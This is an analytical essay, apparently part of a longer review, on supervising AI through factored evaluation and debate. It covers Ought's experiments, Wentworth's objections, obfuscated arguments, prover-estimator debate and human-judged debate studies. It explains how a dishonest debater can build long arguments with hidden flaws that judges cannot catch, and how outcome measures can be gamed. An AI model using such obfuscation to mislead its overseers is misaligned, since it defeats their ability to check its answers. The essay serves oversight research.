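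Indirect evidence contributed to six of the rejections, and it seems a harder problem. A critic may show that a film is innovative by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without using the word. One paragraph in a review described the indignities suffered by a woman named Ruth, including an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck belching smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her new book. Ought read the paragraph as favourable to the film, although no single sentence in it is much evidence of the film's quality. An expert who can quote only a line or two will struggle to convey that favourable view.

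Ought proposed deeper trees for such cases, with room for more subclaims about what each passage implies. But under the weakest-link rule, each step they add is another chance for a true claim to fail. Greater depth will raise recall only if it makes the individual steps much more reliable, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether it does.

Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, advised against reading too much into the low accuracy at depth 2, since it might be specific to film reviews and judges could do better in settings with clearer answers. The errors partly support him. Ought noted that the root claim was not necessarily false in three of the nine false acceptances, and that its truth was ambiguous in five of the twelve false rejections. In these cases, the expert ratings Ought used to score the judges were open to doubt. But an argument about physics or policy can leave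 out crucial evidence just as easily as the one in the banned-film example did.

### Limits of the experiment and proposed fixes

Ought did not believe its results applied to a broad range of claims. Its own employees, who knew what the experiment was for, wrote both the claims and the trees. They were told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support best, and the trees were so small that the claims had to stay close to what the reviews said. Ought took the mixed results as a sign that it had not picked only convenient claims. That is reasonable, but judges might have done even worse on claims someone else had chosen.

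Ought also warned that untrained experts might be worse at supporting false claims than true ones. If this happened here, the judges would have looked better than they were, because some false claims would have failed only because they were argued poorly. A capable malicious expert would make weak arguments less often.

Many participants judged more than one step of the same tree, so they may have picked up context they were not supposed to have. Ought tried to schedule people on different trees, asked them whether they had seen related material, and excluded their judgments if they had. No participant saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. Ought also changed the judges' instructions slightly while collecting data, but did not think this affected the results much.

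For a future experiment, Ought recommended choosing the claims separately from the trees, giving judges the same amount of text at every step, recruiting more participants, and fixing the scoring rules in advance. It also wanted several people to review each root claim before an expert built a tree for it. Ought had not tested any of these changes, or the new kind of rebuttal, when it published the results, and it had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019.

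## What do the experiments imply for supervising AI?

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* reports the last human test of factored evaluation in *Updates*, the publication list on Ought's website. Later entries concern fundraising, forecasting, language models and Elicit, a research assistant that Ought spun off as a separate company. In about 2023, Wei Dai commented on Evans's announcement of the 2020 results, asking, "Is this the final update from Ought about their factored cognition experiments?" He thought the results were inconclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about, but nobody had replied there two years later.

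### From people to language models

Ought kept working on factored cognition but began to use language models for the small tasks. It described its new approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (April 2022). A process-based system consists of steps that people can understand and that they supervise directly. By contrast, developers train an outcome-based system end to end and supervise only its final results. Ought preferred process-based systems because they could help with tasks whose results come too late to learn from, such as forecasts over decades, and because a capable system would have no outcome measure to game. It still considered factored cognition the fundamental problem in building them.

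In 2019, Ought had expected to judge the output of systems trained end to end, but now it hoped to avoid relying on such systems. The new plan still included evaluation. For example, Ought described a search engine that assesses whether a result is trustworthy through narrower questions, such as whether the author is an expert in the field. Ought also conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure, and that it had beaten more structured systems in vision and language. Ought's reasoning explains why it favoured process-based systems, but not why it stopped testing factored evaluation with people.

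Stuhlmüller wrote in online comments that some of Ought's new work involved breaking down questions such as whether a clinical trial used a placebo. Ought's software recorded every step so that a developer could see where the reasoning had gone wrong. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) turns this into a routine. The developer starts with a trivial decomposition, compares its answers with known correct ones, finds the step that failed, splits that step further and tries again. The routine needs known correct answers, and Ought's original problem was hard because it lacked them.

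Elicit ran a more direct test of judging by parts. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) had a language model split a summary into claims, check each claim against the source and combine the verdicts. GPT-4 gave a probability for each claim, and the method multiplied these probabilities. ChatGPT could answer only yes or no, so a single "no" failed the summary, as under Ought's weakest-link rule.

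They tried this on 4,000 summaries from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs accurate summaries with ones containing a subtle fabrication. ChatGPT classified 71.2% correctly when it checked each claim separately, and 63.3% when a single prompt told it to write out all the claims and check them. GPT-4 classified 76.2% correctly with separate checks and 75.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning about the whole summary, a difference of 28 summaries that could easily be chance. Both models are long out of date, and two are too few to establish a trend, but better checkers may benefit less from checking claims separately.

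In a second experiment, models summarised eight scientific abstracts at a time, checked their own summaries sentence by sentence and revised them. For GPT-4, the average number of unsupported claims the checker reported per summary fell from 1.26 to 0.69. In a separate test, GPT-4 looked for false claims in its whole summary at once before revising it, and the number rose from 1.55 to 2.13. These counts came from the same kind of automated check, which probably makes the method look better than it is. George and Stuhlmüller also reviewed about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts. They agreed every time it called a claim supported, and 66% of the time when it called one unsupported. In that sample GPT-4 erred only by being too strict, whereas Ought's judges had tended to believe what they read. Contractors without specialist knowledge also had trouble judging the claims, agreeing with one another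 on only 38% of unsupported ones.

The judge in these experiments was at least as strong as the system it judged. In the second experiment each model checked its own work, and in both experiments the checker could read the source, which Ought's judges could not. George and Stuhlmüller's results suggest that checking claims separately can make a model more careful, but they are not evidence that this method lets a weak judge supervise a system that knows more.

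### Do hard problems come apart?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work, and that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people has seen this. He accepts that some problems split well, but thinks nearly all the problems in alignment would have to, because a single subproblem that people cannot divide without missing some crucial consideration could make the whole effort fail. A commenter who had worked on hardware projects agreed. He wrote that ten people can design a complex device together, but only by constantly explaining things to each other, because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm.

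Wentworth's experimental evidence was a relay that ran from September to November 2018. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes how each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. The players solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One of them recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. A participant had told Wentworth that the relay usually ended when one person ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn.

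An organiser of the relay drew a weaker conclusion. He did not find the relay very informative, because the groups' difficulties might have come from the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software.

Wei Dai questioned the comparison with companies because, in economic theory, most organisational inefficiency comes from people having different interests, which copies of one AI system need not have. Wentworth answered that he had seen coordination fail in startups of about twenty people who did share a goal. He also thought that a persuasive but mistaken message could spread up a tree of helpers even if they all meant well.

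Shah pointed out that when all the workers are copies, only one has to learn an elaborate way of working together, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this and said that testing such protocols with people should be a high priority. He was less persuaded by Shah's other argument, that a hundred rounds of iterated amplification would approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies that no human organisation could, because in his experience organisations get worse as they grow.

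Shah remembered Ought picking especially hard tasks, where success would have gone a long way towards a case for safety, rather than tasks so easy that failure would have ruled out factored cognition. Before anyone played the relay, he had predicted that ten minutes would be close to hopeless for one of its problems. If he is right about Ought's aims, the disappointing results should lower confidence in the method only a little. But it is also hard to get strong evidence against a hypothesis from a research programme designed this way.

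Both the relay and Wentworth's examples from business are about generating answers, not evaluating them. The relay players had to find a solution in pieces, without an expert who already knew it, rival answers or a judge. Factored evaluation can succeed on a problem that nobody could solve in ten-minute turns, if an expert can solve it and then defend the solution in small pieces. The relay is therefore weak evidence for or against factored evaluation.

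Wentworth's worry about crucial considerations also applies to evaluation. Ought's judges accepted most of the false claims they did because the argument had left out evidence, which is how one would expect a badly split judgment to fail. But for evaluation, it seems to me too strong to require that nearly every problem split. If a judge rejects answers that can't be split cleanly, people can't use AI for those questions, or can't use it safely, whereas if the judge accepts them, training rewards wrong answers. How much of Wentworth's objection survives depends on which the judge does, and it is possible to design the evaluation so that the judge rejects them.

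### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Experiments on debate at OpenAI in late 2019 revealed a harder problem for evaluation. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short but tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The debaters understood the physics, but they had to convince judges who did not. The researchers revised the rules several times, but the rules still could not handle one kind of dishonest argument.

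This was the argument with a well-hidden flaw, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument. It is long and has a few faulty steps, and neither debater knows where they are, although both may know the conclusion is wrong.

A dishonest debater doesn't need much skill to make such an argument. They pick a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports their answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way, using another subclaim. After enough repetitions, they have probably assumed several substantial falsehoods, which together can support almost any conclusion. They don't need to know which of their assumptions are false.

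Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who examines 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. Asking the honest expert doesn't help, because they can truthfully say only that any given step has a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one. Every step therefore passes, and under the weakest-link rule the argument passes too. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't help either. If the judge is 99.9% sure of each step and treats the steps as independent, they will estimate a 37% chance that the whole argument is right. They will give the same estimate for a sound argument of the same length if they can't be any surer of its steps, so they have to accept both arguments or reject both.

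This problem goes beyond the one Ought ran into, where judges missed flaws that someone with the full review could see, because better judges and better-written steps would not be enough to solve it. Barnes and Christiano think it may limit iterated amplification as well as debate, since a helper who answers one subquestion is no better placed to find the error. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws, and that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

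Ought's trees, with about four steps each, were too small for this problem to arise. The physics arguments also required much finer judgments than Ought's experiments did. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano had partly written out, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was roughly 100% against 96%, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Ought's best setting in 2020 required only 23% confidence to accept a step.

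### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw in the other side's argument. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument into subclaims. A second system, the estimator, only states how probable each subclaim is. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The game continues with that subclaim, and a human judgment settles the bet at the last level. The prover earns more the further off the estimator was, but only if the prover bet in the right direction.

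A prover gains little from a confusing argument if it can't find the flaw itself. Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point.

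The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of levels, and let ρ measure how fragile the argument is, in a sense explained below.

- An honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. This holds if the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up and has an argument that is stable enough.
- For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most s/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small error, where s is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This half does not require stability.

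A prover that is right 60% of the time can expect at most about 60% of the reward guaranteed to a reliably honest one, so the prover does better by being honest. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but only by a limited factor.

Stability means that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps is more fragile. If each step is wrong 1% of the time, and no two are wrong at once, the conclusion is wrong 10% of the time, so ρ is 10.

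The difference matters because the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρᵈ. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates for the drug claim and 100,000 for the ten-step argument, which is no better than opening branches of the tree at random. Ought's weakest-link rule treats every argument as fragile. When an honest prover has only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects them along with the dishonest ones, which is safer than accepting both.

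The theorem has other limits. Its bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, although training might need far less. The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. It builds one by a procedure that nobody could run, because every step requires the true answers. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The first version of the theorem also defined stability in a way that made the proof fail. Three of the authors found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

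Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it solved her original examples. She thought ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated had always been a way to stay safe, and that the hard part was recognising honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. The protocol does that only for stable arguments, and nobody yet knows how many important questions have them.

Ought's results are most relevant to the last move of the debate, where a person judges one small piece without seeing the rest. The proof assumes this judgment is correct, but in Ought's 2020 experiments, people in much the same position gave widely different ratings to the same step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems still to solve.

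### Judges who see the whole exchange

The alternative is to let one judge follow the entire argument. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University, tested this with people in 2023. The experts, most of them from the university's debating team, had read a science-fiction story about 28,000 characters long. The judge, who had not read it, had to choose between two answers to a difficult question about it. In each round an expert could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software had verified. The judge could comment and ask questions, but each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

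For comparison, other sessions had a single expert, or consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Some questions were ambiguous, so even a perfect judge might have scored only about 92.5%. In debates, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story.

The advantage of debate seems to have come from the presence of an opponent. It did not come from more evidence, because consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters combined. When a consultant misled a judge, it was usually because the judge never saw the decisive passage. In a debate, one of the debaters has a reason to quote that passage, and a claim that the other side doesn't challenge becomes somewhat more credible.

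Ought's 2020 judges also had an opponent helping them, but that opponent could only supply quotations. A judge who reads the whole exchange can also notice that an expert has dodged a question, ask about something missing, and get a plain explanation of why a true quotation is misleading. These would have helped with the banned film. The 84% can't be compared directly with the 69% that Ought's judges reached at depth 2, because the texts, questions and scoring were all different, and neither study gave the same arguments to both kinds of judge. The sessions in which judges read everything were also only about 1,000 words long, while Ought designed factored evaluation for arguments that no single person could read.

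The result with human experts did not hold for the AI debaters of the time. With GPT-4 in the experts' role, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at finding evidence and, as a consultant, bad at lying. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a better result for debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject judges already had opinions about. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% went from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9% after a consultancy. Judges with sceptical views changed their minds in similar ways after debates and consultancies.

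A judge who sees everything can still pick the wrong side. In the early free-form debates at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues found that even very capable judges who spent about an hour could not reliably pick the honest side, because the dishonest debater kept steering away from the weak points. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time because they thought honesty should have a clear and systematic advantage before anyone uses debate to train an AI system. The New York judges did not reach that level, even though their questions were about fiction rather than physics.
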